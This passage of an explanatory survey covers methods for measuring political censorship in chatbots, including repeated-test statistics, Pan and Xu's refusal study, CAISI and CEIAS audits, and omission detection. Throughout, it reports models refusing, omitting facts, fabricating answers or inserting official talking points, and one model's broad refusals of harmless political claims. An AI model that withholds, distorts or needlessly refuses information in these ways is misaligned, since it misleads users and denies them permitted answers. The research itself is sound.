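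Chinese models also differ from each other. The China Media Project asked several chatbots about the 2023 trial of Huang Xueqin and Wang Jianbing for "subverting state power." DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 refused to discuss it, while Ernie and Doubao gave detailed answers.

An average over a few models can still depend heavily on which ones are included. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave four Chinese and four American models 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation, and 58 comparably harmful non-political ones. The gap in refusal rates between the Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. When the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini, that figure fell to −0.9 points.

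A second substitute is the same model's answer in another language. According to *State media control influences large language models* (2026), commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English, so the English answer might show what the Chinese one lacks. The comparison fails if a model is equally restricted in both languages. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes tests of three Chinese chatbots with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. The results in English, French and Japanese were almost identical to those in Mandarin, so a researcher who only compared languages might have concluded that nothing was missing.

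Researchers can also list in advance the facts an answer should contain. Pan and Xu required an answer about Gao Yu to say that she is a journalist who was arrested, and an answer about *Nineteen Eighty-Four* to identify it as a novel and name its author. This method doesn't depend on another chatbot, but someone has to choose the facts. An answer that called Gao Yu a journalist and praised the police for arresting her would pass. A longer list would catch more omissions but would also penalize answers that are merely short. Pan and Xu's scoring agreed with human judges 83 percent of the time. The remaining 17 percent is large compared with the models' rates of complete inaccuracy, which range from 6 to 22 percent.

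Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions the killings in Beijing and the answer does not, the researcher has good evidence that the model had the information. This reasoning is probably the closest equivalent to the original text of a blocked page, but many models don't produce it, and some companies hide it. Training may also have removed the same facts from the reasoning. A model's explanation of its own refusal is weaker evidence. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models cited policies against criticizing named leaders but did not apply those policies to other leaders.

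The last substitute is a control question, which helps rule out a weak model as the explanation. However, it can't show which facts are missing from a particular answer, and choosing one takes judgment. Pan and Xu marked 30 of their 145 questions as less sensitive. They classed the Great Chinese Famine as less sensitive but the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to it, as sensitive. They checked their choices by searching Baidu, which is itself censored, so a subject could pass if only the official account of it was available. If answers to some of the control questions are censored too, the comparison will understate censorship.

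These substitutes fail for different reasons, so a finding is more convincing when two of them agree.

### One test can miss a block

Researchers repeat website tests to remove noise, but when they repeat a question to a chatbot, the variation in its responses is part of what they want to measure. If a service blocks a question 30 percent of the time, nearly a third of the people who ask it get no answer.

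If a chatbot blocks a question 30 percent of the time, a researcher who asks it once has a 70 percent chance of getting an answer and concluding that the service allows it. If the researcher asks five times, each in a new chat, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, and the chance of five blocks is 0.3⁵, or 0.2 percent. Whether the question counts as censored therefore depends heavily on whether the researcher requires one block or five.

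| Rule for calling the question censored | Chance that it meets the rule |
|---|---|
| Blocked in a single test | 30% |
| Blocked at least once in five tests | 83% |
| Blocked in most of five tests | 16% |
| Blocked in all five tests | 0.2% |

Output filters are often inconsistent. Of 349 queries that these filters blocked at least once, Ablove and colleagues saw only 29 blocked in all five runs. Two teams with identical data could therefore publish very different lists of censored questions, depending on how many blocked runs they required. It's safer to report how often each question was blocked than to sort questions into censored and uncensored.

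Five successful answers are also weak evidence that a service never blocks a question. Even if the service blocked it 45 percent of the time, all five tests would return answers about one time in 20. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one block, a researcher needs nine tests if the blocking rate is 30 percent and 59 if it is 5 percent.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary, using harmful requests instead of political ones. He put 876 prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each, under different random settings. An LLM judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts got answers in more than one category.

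For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer agreed with the overall verdict 92.5 percent of the time. That average makes single tests look more reliable than they are on prompts with varying verdicts, because about 70 percent of the prompts got the same verdict every time and left no room for error. On the remaining prompts, a single test was wrong roughly a quarter of the time. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, while requests about self-harm almost always got the same treatment. If the same is true of political questions, single tests will be least reliable on borderline subjects.

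Most models have a setting called temperature, and setting it to zero removes the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely next token. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it just to get steadier results, because that changes the behavior under study. If the first word of the reply decides whether the model refuses, a question that it normally refuses 30 percent of the time would always get an answer at zero, and one that it refuses 60 percent of the time would never get one. In practice the average refusal rate may hardly change. DeepSeek refused 36.5 percent of Pan and Xu's questions both at zero and at 0.7.

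Setting the temperature to zero does not make the results fully repeatable. Larsen found that the verdict still changed for 5 to 12 percent of prompts, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware and because the judge was inconsistent.

### Why 14,500 answers may be worth 181

Asking a model the same question 100 times gives a good estimate of how it handles that question. If the question is about one dissident, the answers reveal much less about how the model handles Chinese politics in general.

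Pan and Xu's design called for asking each model 145 questions in each of 100 conversations, which comes to 14,500 answers. Treating these as 14,500 independent pieces of evidence would be a mistake known as pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, gives the standard correction, which comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

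Here n is the number of answers per question, and ρ (rho) measures how similar the answers to one question are. If the model always refuses some questions and never refuses the others, ρ is 1, and repeating a question adds no information. If answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, ρ is 0, and each answer counts as an independent observation.

A ρ of 0.8 is plausible if models treat most questions the same way nearly every time. With 100 answers per question, the design effect would then be 1 + 99 × 0.8, or 80.2. The 14,500 answers would carry as much information about the overall refusal rate as about 181 independent ones (14,500 / 80.2).

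For a model that refuses 36 percent of the time, the naive 95 percent margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points, while the corrected margin is about 7 points. A difference between two models can therefore look decisive when it could easily be due to the choice of questions.

More repetition soon stops helping, as the same formula shows:

| Times each of the 145 questions is asked | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers |
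|---|---|---|
| 1 | 145 | 145 |
| 5 | 725 | 173 |
| 10 | 1,450 | 177 |
| 100 | 14,500 | 181 |

Asking each of the 145 questions 100 times instead of ten takes 13,050 more answers but adds the equivalent of only four independent answers. Asking 290 questions ten times each would take 2,900 answers in total and give the equivalent of 354 independent answers. Repeats are still useful for studying individual questions, such as one that a filter blocks 30 percent of the time.

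To calculate the error correctly, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then measuring how much those averages vary between questions. Another method, used by the software library *evalci* (2026), is to recalculate the result on many random selections of the data, keeping all the answers to a question together. Both methods treat the answers to one question as a single group, which is called clustering the errors by question.

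Pan and Xu avoided the mistake by using questions as the unit in their statistical comparison. Their standard error for the difference between two models' refusal rates is about 3.4 percentage points. DeepSeek's refusal rate of 36 percent is more than ten standard errors above GPT-3.5's rate of zero, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, and the gap of about 4 points is too small to show whether it or DeepSeek refuses more. Comparing the two models question by question might settle this, since both received the same questions.

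Questions can form groups too. Ablove and colleagues' 240 queries were 80 questions, each written in English and two Chinese scripts. Miller found that accounting for such groups nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats its questions in several languages. Liu and colleagues cluster their standard errors by topic for a similar reason.

A claim about Chinese models in general also depends on how many models the researchers tested. Four Chinese and four American models can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways. Liu and colleagues calculated the gap for every division, and about 17 of the 70 produced one at least as large as the 18.4 points they observed. A gap of that size could therefore easily arise by chance, and asking the same eight models more questions would not increase the number of models.

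### A refusal rate depends on the list

King, Pan and Roberts could calculate a deletion rate because they had collected a definite set of posts. A chatbot has no equivalent set, because people can ask about Tiananmen in an unlimited number of ways. As Liu and colleagues point out, a chatbot's restrictions apply to requests, and each new wording is another request.

A model's refusal rate therefore depends on which questions it is asked. If a model refuses 80 percent of questions about activists and 10 percent of questions about national leaders, a researcher can get any rate between 10 and 80 percent by changing the mix. Pan and Xu's list has 36 questions on sovereignty, mostly about Taiwan and Hong Kong, and only 12 on democratic movements, the topic that BaiChuan refused most often. BaiChuan's overall refusal rate was 60 percent, and it would probably have been higher if the list had included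 more questions about activists and fewer about Taiwan.

Pan and Xu took their questions from events that censors had suppressed on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and blocked Wikipedia pages. This is a sensible way to find censorship, but the resulting rate mostly describes subjects already known to be sensitive. Such a list will also miss refusals that few researchers would expect. For example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and they suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have been the reason.

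The list introduces Ai Weiwei as a "pro-democracy activist," and Pan and Xu acknowledge that calling him an artist might have produced different results.

A random sample of real conversations would give a more meaningful total, but usually only the companies have those conversations. Even such a sample would underestimate the effect of censorship if users had learned not to ask about certain subjects. For now, researchers can publish their questions, report results separately for each topic, and compare rates only when they come from the same list of questions. A rise from 20 to 40 percent on an unchanged list is informative, even though neither figure measures the chatbot's overall rate.

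### Refusals that only one person sees

Other people may have read a post before it was deleted, and a researcher may have saved a copy. A chatbot's refusal normally appears on one person's screen, so outsiders can't later count how many users received it. Researchers have to prompt the chatbot themselves to get refusals, and they should save every answer in full because there may be no other copy.

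Company reports fill part of this gap for search engines and social media. Google's *Transparency Report* counts government requests to remove material from its products. One edition gives a total of 489,007 requests since 2011, naming 5,605,014 items. Maynard explains in *Transparency Data* that an item is a piece of content, such as a web address or a video, and that a single request can name many. Maynard, a main author of the report's section on Greater China for ten years, lets readers explore the figures across 160 countries, 42 products and 22 reasons for removal. The data also show how Google responded. The Oversight Board notes that Meta and X publish information on such requests too.

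AI companies mainly publish counts of requests for user data. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 620 "non-content requests," 146 "content requests" and 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026, all of them for data about users. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two content requests, which it defines as legal demands for material such as users' prompts and the chatbot's responses. A reader used to Google's report could easily mistake "content requests" for requests to remove content. Neither set of figures includes government requests to change what a chatbot will write.

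The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report the orders they receive from member states, including orders to act against illegal content. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, which covers ChatGPT and several other services, reports that OpenAI received none. The figure covers only formal orders from EU countries, so it does not rule out informal pressure, or demands from governments outside the EU.

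More information may become available because the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August 2026, which brings it under the strictest part of the Digital Services Act. The law firm Slaughter and May gives January 2027 as the compliance deadline in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). But in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect that many questions about the decision will remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

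The Oversight Board wants AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model's output at any stage, from training to public use. It also wants them to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an answer. Both disclosures would help researchers establish who ordered a restriction. But a count of requests would be less useful than it is for web pages, because a single instruction about how to train a model could change millions of answers, while a request to delete a video affects only that video.

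### Language, access and new versions

The results of a website-blocking test depend mainly on where it is run, but for a chatbot the language of the question may matter more. Ablove and colleagues found the same pattern of input blocking in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, but several services blocked largely different questions in English and in Chinese. None of those three places is in mainland China, so the test doesn't show whether users there get the same treatment.

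Ablove and colleagues recorded which questions set off a filter, while the tests of three Chinese chatbots, which gave almost identical results in four languages, looked at whether the chatbot refused or repeated the official account. These findings may not conflict, because a service could filter different questions in each language and still give a reader the same general impression. Researchers therefore need to test each language separately and say which kind of restriction they are counting.

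How a researcher accesses the model also affects the result. Pan and Xu collected answers through APIs, but when they tried the services by hand, they found censorship could affect a whole conversation or account. On Ernie Bot, certain prompts brought up a suggestion to change the subject, and the earlier conversation then disappeared from the user's history. A study that records single answers through an API would miss this. The API is still the better choice for studying the model itself, as long as researchers don't present the results as what users of the app see.

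Finally, the chatbot may change before the study is published. All five services that Ablove and colleagues tested in March 2025 had changed since January of that year. Pan and Xu's article appeared in 2026, but seven of its nine models date from 2023. If a company replaces a model without releasing its parameters, nobody outside the company can repeat the original test. Researchers can at least record the exact version and date, save the raw answers, and repeat some of the questions after each update. They can also keep a copy of an open-weight model so that others can check the results years later.

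## Putting the same political questions to many models

The simplest way to compare chatbots is to ask models from several countries the same political questions and count what each one withholds. Pan and Xu published the best-known study of this kind in February 2026. Other researchers have applied the idea to newer Chinese models and to chatbots from Russia, India and the Gulf, but the quality of their results varies widely.

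### 145 questions and nine models

All of Pan and Xu's questions begin "Please tell me about" and then name a subject, such as a person, an event or a law. Their supplement lists the source of each question. Seventy-four match Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Another 57 come from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and 14 from events that King, Pan and Roberts studied in their work on deleted posts.

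Pan and Xu wrote the list in June 2023 and used it again in 2025. Reusing it keeps the two rounds comparable, but the Human Rights Watch reports stop at 2022, so the list has no questions about recent events such as the November 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns.

Four of the models are Chinese: BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025. The other five are GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and an "uncensored" version of Llama 2, all from 2023, and GPT-4o from 2025. These five come from only two model families, OpenAI's GPT series and Meta's Llama 2.

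Each model received the whole list of questions in 100 separate conversations, in a new random order each time, although Ernie Bot had fewer than 100 at some settings. A sensitive question can affect later answers in the same conversation. Shuffling spreads this effect evenly over the questions but does not remove it from the average. If a question about Tiananmen makes a model more likely to refuse later questions, the study will overstate how often the model refuses someone who asks only one question.

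### Counting refusals by keyword

People first read the answers and noted the phrases models use when they decline. Pan and Xu turned these into an automated rule that counts a reply as a refusal if it is no longer than 100 characters and contains a keyword such as the Chinese for "sorry," "I cannot" or "I do not know." The length limit keeps the rule from counting a full answer that merely opens with an apology. Empty replies, which were rare, also count as refusals.

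The rule agreed with human and LLM judgments more than 90 percent of the time. Pan and Xu chose it over LLM labeling because it is simple and transparent. It also always gives the same count for the same answers, which an LLM judge may not.

The rule can miss a refusal. The reply that there was "no official information" about the activist Wei Jingsheng contains none of Pan and Xu's keywords, so the rule counts it as an answer.

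The rule can also count an honest answer as a refusal. One question asks about a 2013 protest in Pantu, a village in Xiamen. If a model replies, "Sorry, I do not know about this event," the rule records a refusal even if the reply is true. It would count a made-up account of the protest as an answer. Some of the refusals on obscure local events may therefore be admissions of ignorance. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the refusals about democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests, the topic on which BaiChuan refused most often.

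### What the models refused and got wrong

The table gives Pan and Xu's results for questions in Chinese. Lengths are in characters and exclude refusals. A range means that results differed between temperature settings.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Average length, all questions | Average length, 30 less sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60.2% | 8.3% | 337 | 422 |
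| DeepSeek | 36.5% | 21.5–22.6% | 386–425 | 579–602 |
| Ernie Bot | 31.7–32.0% | 17.7% | 244–251 | 321–325 |
| ChatGLM | 9.9% | 8.6% | 447 | 457 |
| Llama 2 (uncensored) | 2.8% | Not measured | 328 | 331 |
| GPT-4 | 1.6–2.4% | 10.0–10.7% | 382–390 | 413–416 |
| Llama 2 | 1.3% | Not measured | 318 | 322 |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.1% | 7.8–8.0% | 965–998 | 1,102–1,125 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 6.2–7.1% | 513–518 | 541–550 |

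The difference in refusals is the strongest result, because every Chinese model refused more often than every non-Chinese model. If the nine models were independent, the four Chinese models would have the four highest refusal rates by chance in only one of 126 cases. But models from the same family tend to behave alike, and these nine come from only six families, four of them Chinese. Chance would give the four Chinese families the highest refusal rates in one of 15 cases.

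The evidence on length is weaker. Averaged by model, answers from the Chinese models are about 359 characters long, and those from the other models are about 506. Without GPT-4o, the other models' average falls to about 387, and most of the difference disappears.

Comparing each model with itself is more informative. DeepSeek's answers to the whole list were about 31 percent shorter than its answers to the less sensitive questions, while GPT-4's were 7 percent shorter and GPT-4o's 12 percent. Some shortening is expected, since there is less to write about a village protest than about Mao Zedong, but the American models' answers shrank much less on the same questions.

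Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into refutation (the reply about Wei Jingsheng), avoidance (the answer that left out the Great Firewall), and fabrication (the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist). They don't report how common each type is. Those proportions would be useful because a lecture about obeying the law is much harder to explain as a mistake than an invented fact.

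Accuracy doesn't separate the two groups as clearly as refusals do. BaiChuan and ChatGLM were completely wrong less often than GPT-4, and their rates were not significantly different from GPT-3.5's. Only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek had notably high rates, and DeepSeek's was the highest. Pan and Xu describe DeepSeek as matching the most advanced American models, so general weakness is unlikely to explain its errors.

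BaiChuan's low rate of inaccurate answers may also be misleading, because a model can lower that rate by refusing questions it would otherwise get wrong. BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, so Pan and Xu must have counted refusals separately from inaccurate answers. If the 8.3 percent is a share of all replies, as their regression suggests, it amounts to about 21 percent of the replies in which BaiChuan gave an answer. The same calculation gives about 10 percent for both ChatGLM and GPT-4.

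### Testing the rival explanations

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese companies restrict political answers to comply with the 2023 Interim Measures. They test this against other reasons why Chinese models might behave differently.

One possibility is that the models learned from Chinese text in which censors had already removed the facts. In that case, the same model should refuse much less in English. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. (They did not test Ernie Bot in English.)

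Gaps in Chinese training text are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. The test can't show whether developers also removed sensitive material from the English training text, because a model trained that way would lack the facts in both languages. It also can't distinguish post-training from filters, since either could stop an answer in any language.

Chinese models might also refuse more often because their developers serve customers with different preferences, or have less money and computing power. To check, Pan and Xu looked at the 30 less sensitive questions. A model that was generally weak or cautious should have refused these too. But the Chinese models refused far fewer of the less sensitive questions than of the more sensitive ones, and the gap between them and the other models was smaller.

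But the less sensitive questions differ from the others in more than sensitivity. Twelve of the 30 are about national leaders and policies, and none are about ethnic issues or democratic movements. Many of the subjects are also very famous. Even without censorship, a model with patchy knowledge would do better on Mao Zedong or the 1911 Revolution than on the protest in Pantu. Questions about equally obscure protests in other countries would be a better control.

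The American models' low refusal rates only partly answer this objection, because those models may have been more likely to make up answers. The 30 questions also cannot rule out commercial caution, since a company that avoided political trouble to protect its business, without any order from the state, would produce the same pattern of refusals.

Release dates may also help explain the refusal rates. The tested version of ChatGLM, released before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, refused 10 percent of the questions. The three Chinese models released later refused between 32 and 60 percent. But ChatGLM is only one early model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might explain the difference.

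Pan and Xu are right not to claim proof that regulation caused the refusals. The results do show selective restriction of political subjects, and the Chinese rules and enforcement reports make compliance the most plausible reason for much of it. It is impossible to tell from the answers how much of the restriction is due to compliance.

### Newer Chinese models

Only one of the Chinese models in the study dates from after 2023. Audits of newer models have mostly looked for official framing, which a keyword rule can't detect.

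CAISI, a US government center that evaluates AI models, calculates the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party (CCP) talking points that a model agrees with. It calls this the "CCP alignment score" and interprets a higher score as more censorship, although a model can score high without refusing anything. Its first test, in September 2025, used 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models.

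CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded the question set since testing DeepSeek V3.1, so the two results don't show that Kimi is twice as restricted as that model. On the expanded set, Kimi's Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested.

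The score covers only one government's talking points. An American model could repeat the US government's position on every subject and still score zero. CAISI may also have stopped publishing these results, according to reports cited in an August 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

*Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, looks for official framing in answers about countries other than China. CEIAS asked four Chinese models 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan, once in English and once in Chinese. Some questions were about food or geography, and others were about human rights or political opposition. An LLM judge marked whether material about China had replaced the answer.

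When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. On the ten most sensitive topics, excluding Taiwan, the four models together turned to China like this in 24 percent of English answers and 59 percent of Chinese ones. GLM-5's rate rose from 8 percent in English to 62 percent in Chinese, while Qwen 3.5's was about 14 percent in both. The models answered questions about food and geography normally for every country except Taiwan, so they weren't simply inserting China into every answer.

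CEIAS asked each question only once per language and tested only Chinese models. It reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosting companies, some of which may add their own instructions. The rates are therefore those an OpenRouter user might have seen that April, and the same model run on someone's own computer might behave differently.

A comparison group of harmless claims matters because some models avoid politics in general. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 models would go along with various political claims, including criticisms of China that appear in mainstream Western reporting. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied with 83 percent of the claims critical of China but only 70 percent of the harmless ones. Its refusals reflect broad political caution, which a researcher could easily have mistaken for censorship about China without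 the harmless claims.

Counting refusals can also give the wrong impression of how a company's models are changing. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models that accept both images and text, seven of them Chinese. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell while official framing rose, so someone using Pan and Xu's keyword rule would have concluded that Qwen was becoming more open.

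The four Qwen models also differed in size, and the newest had a different architecture, so a change in censorship policy may not fully explain their different results. In one part of the study, the models received no image, only a request to introduce a person or event, much like Pan and Xu's questions. Official framing was most common in this part, at 36.5 percent of answers.

Yang and colleagues also found that asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of official framing, and the shift appeared in every model, including the two non-Chinese ones. CAISI and CEIAS found large differences between languages too. Pan and Xu's English test measured refusals, which varied less between languages. Their argument that training text can't explain the difference between Chinese and other models may therefore be sound for refusals but weaker for official framing.

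### Chatbots from Russia, India and the Gulf

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models in six languages and found that censorship mostly matched each developer's home audience.

In a smaller audit, *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi (2026) put seven questions about claims relating to the war in Ukraine to Alice and five other chatbots in English, Ukrainian and Russian. One was whether Ukraine had staged the massacre of civilians in Bucha. In Russian, Alice refused none of the questions and endorsed Kremlin propaganda in 86 percent of its answers, while in English it refused 86 percent of the questions.

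The 86 percent figure represents six of seven questions. If the seven were a random sample of such questions, the true rate could be from about 42 to nearly 100 percent. The evidence for a difference between languages is stronger. Six questions went from a refusal in English to an answer in Russian and none went the other way, and a split that one-sided would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. The result for DeepSeek is also based on very few answers, since the 29 percent of its Russian answers that used Kremlin terminology were two out of seven.

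The best evidence from this audit is a single recording. Asked in English about Bucha, Alice wrote an accurate answer, which the service then replaced with a refusal. So the model could answer accurately, and something in the service withheld the answer. Samokhodskyi calls this deliberate censorship. That claim goes further than the method page of *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, where Samokhodskyi writes that the aim is not to prove intent or infer causes.

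The Russian government may not have wanted refusals. In May 2024 Valery Fadeyev, the head of the presidential human rights council, complained that Alice and another Russian chatbot would not answer questions about Bucha and the status of eastern Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Companies may refuse more than officials ask because they think silence is safer. By January 2026 Alice was answering such questions in Russian with the Kremlin's version. This resembles the change in Qwen, but the only earlier evidence is an official's complaint, so nobody can tell how much Alice's answers changed.

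GigaChat 3, another Russian model, behaved quite differently. *Iva's Shortform*, an online post, describes a quick check of the model with 21 sensitive questions. The model refused three in Russian and showed a pro-Russian bias in three. Qwen showed a pro-government bias in 19 of 21 answers to a similar set about China. Iva ran a public copy of GigaChat, which bypasses any filters in Sber's own app, so the result may understate the refusals and bias that Russian users encounter. An LLM wrote the questions and analyzed the answers.

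The most useful test in India, Lingua Sinica's *Leapfrogging to Autocratic AI* from early 2025, examined modified versions of DeepSeek offered by two Indian companies, Krutrim and Yotta. The testers asked each question twice and put the same questions to unmodified versions on other platforms. Yotta's chatbot gave the same answers as the original, including praise for China's record in Xinjiang. Krutrim's version discussed China in detail but refused to answer any question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, including who he is.

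Pan and Xu compared models that differ in almost every respect. Krutrim, by contrast, began with a DeepSeek model that answered questions about Modi, so the refusals in its version must come from something Krutrim added. Lingua Sinica suggests that a government advisory on AI and elections probably applied to a company of Krutrim's size. But when asked about India's fall in a press freedom ranking, Krutrim's own model, Krutrim V2, answered, while its version of DeepSeek refused. A legal requirement should have affected both models, so the rules alone can't explain the difference. The article gives no refusal rates.

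Most of the published figures for the Gulf come from developers' safety tests, which are hard to interpret as measures of censorship. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, gives safety rates above 98 percent on topics that are sensitive in the Arab world. *Testing LLMs safety in Arabic from two perspectives*, from MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university that helped develop the first Jais model, lists human rights and freedom of expression among the sensitive subjects in its own test. A model that politely avoided a question about a jailed activist might count as safe, so an open model and a heavily censored one could both score high. A researcher would need to know which facts the answers contained to tell them apart.

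The claim that Saudi Arabia's Humain Chat censors its answers rests mainly on suspicion. Gizmodo's *Saudi AI Firm Launches Halal Chatbot* treats censorship as certain because a government agency started the project and the country restricts speech online. These are good reasons to test the chatbot, but they don't show whether it censors its answers.

### What small tests by hand can establish

Journalists and advocacy groups often type questions directly into the apps. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), which campaigns for press freedom, did this with DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. RSF published examples of the answers but did not calculate rates.

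A single example can prove that a restriction exists. When RSF asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as soon as the chatbot began to write "Liu." Pan and Xu could not have seen this deletion through an API. RSF had set its accounts' location to New York, so the restriction was not limited to users in China.

Examples can't show how common a restriction is, or whether one chatbot is more restricted than another. RSF reports that DeepSeek refused most often but gives no counts, so a reader can't tell whether the difference was large. RSF also didn't ask any American chatbot the same questions. People who write up such tests tend to choose the most striking answers, which may be unusual.

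RSF also gave no counts to support its finding that answers in four languages were almost identical. CEIAS measured a large difference between English and Chinese for most of the models it tested. Both results may be right, since RSF used the apps and asked about China itself. But without counts, RSF could easily have missed a rise like the one CEIAS found for DeepSeek, from 35 to 75 percent.

A small test is more informative if the researcher decides in advance how to classify the answers. In *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, Zhang (2025) gave five chatbots the same questions and sorted the answers by tone, framing and whether the chatbot refused. Asked to introduce Xi Jinping, DeepSeek and Doubao gave flattering accounts. The Chinese chatbots refused to answer when asked why Xi was consolidating so much power.

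Every question on Pan and Xu's list has the neutral form that got Zhang an answer. The Chinese models in their study refused very few questions about leaders, but might have refused many more if the questions had invited criticism.

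## Finding omissions and official framing in answers that look complete

Yang and colleagues gave a photograph of tanks beside Tiananmen Square in June 1989 to Qwen2-VL, an Alibaba model that can describe images. Its output described the scene as a military parade and included the phrase "a sense of grandeur and national pride." Pan and Xu's keyword rule would count this as a normal answer because it contains no apology and no "I cannot."

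Researchers usually have no uncensored original to check against, so they have compared answers that look complete with other models' answers on the same subject, with the same model's written reasoning, and with lists of facts they wrote in advance.

### What most models mention and one leaves out

Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to "tell me about" 2,371 politicians, activists, diplomats and soldiers. They asked in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), skipping those a model didn't support, and collected 156,486 answers. Seven of the models are American, three Chinese, two Russian, one French and one Israeli.

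They call refusals "hard censorship" and answers that leave out notable facts "soft censorship." In its work on search engines, the Citizen Lab instead used "soft censorship" for results that come only from approved sources.

Noels and colleagues divide refusals into three types. An error refusal is an error message from the service. A canned refusal is a fixed text that appears word for word in answers about many different people. All other refusals are "generated." The researchers assume that errors and canned texts come from filters and that generated refusals come from post-training. If so, outsiders can easily guess which of the two produced a refusal. Only DeepSeek and Gemini returned errors, while GigaChat, YandexGPT and occasionally Baidu's Wenxiaoyan sent canned texts.

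The researchers used an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers, to find generated refusals by comparing each answer with the person's Wikipedia summary. They set aside answers that described the wrong person as hallucinations, whereas Pan and Xu treated completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship. Hallucinations made up 8.8 percent of the answers and refusals 3.3 percent, so this choice greatly affects how much censorship is measured.

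Some answers were labeled refusals for reasons other than censorship. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two famous men had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the judge labeled this a refusal.

DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about people born elsewhere. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures, but its answers about them often left things out. Counting only refusals would have made Wenxiaoyan look like the most open of the three Chinese models on Chinese politics.

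To measure omissions, Noels and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash check each answer about a person against the UN's 17 development goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and 14 international crimes such as genocide and corruption. For each item, Gemini recorded whether the answer praised the person for advancing the cause or accused the person of harming it. For example, if at least 80 percent of the models accuse a politician of corruption and another model describes the same politician without mentioning it, that counts as an omission.

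Claude, Wenxiaoyan and YandexGPT tended to have the highest omission rates. They also wrote the shortest answers, averaging between 1,011 and 1,155 tokens, compared with 1,687 for GPT-4o, the next shortest. Noels and colleagues did not adjust for length, so these three models may have omitted more simply because they write less about everyone.

The results for China depend on very few people. In English, the models agreed about a crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so one omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points.

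The 80 percent rule can also hide the omissions that a researcher most wants to find. If all three Chinese models leave out the same accusation, at most 11 of the 14 models can mention it, or 79 percent. The accusation then falls below the threshold, and the method records no omission for any of the three.

Noels and colleagues also warn that the method may overstate how much non-Western models omit, because most of the panel is Western. A lower threshold would catch more shared omissions but would also count ordinary disagreements about a politician as censorship.

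### What the model writes before it answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its API returns both texts. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. They took 646 topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles removed by Chinese censors, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each one as a social issue in China. They also asked about 20 control topics, such as the death of Elizabeth II and global warming.

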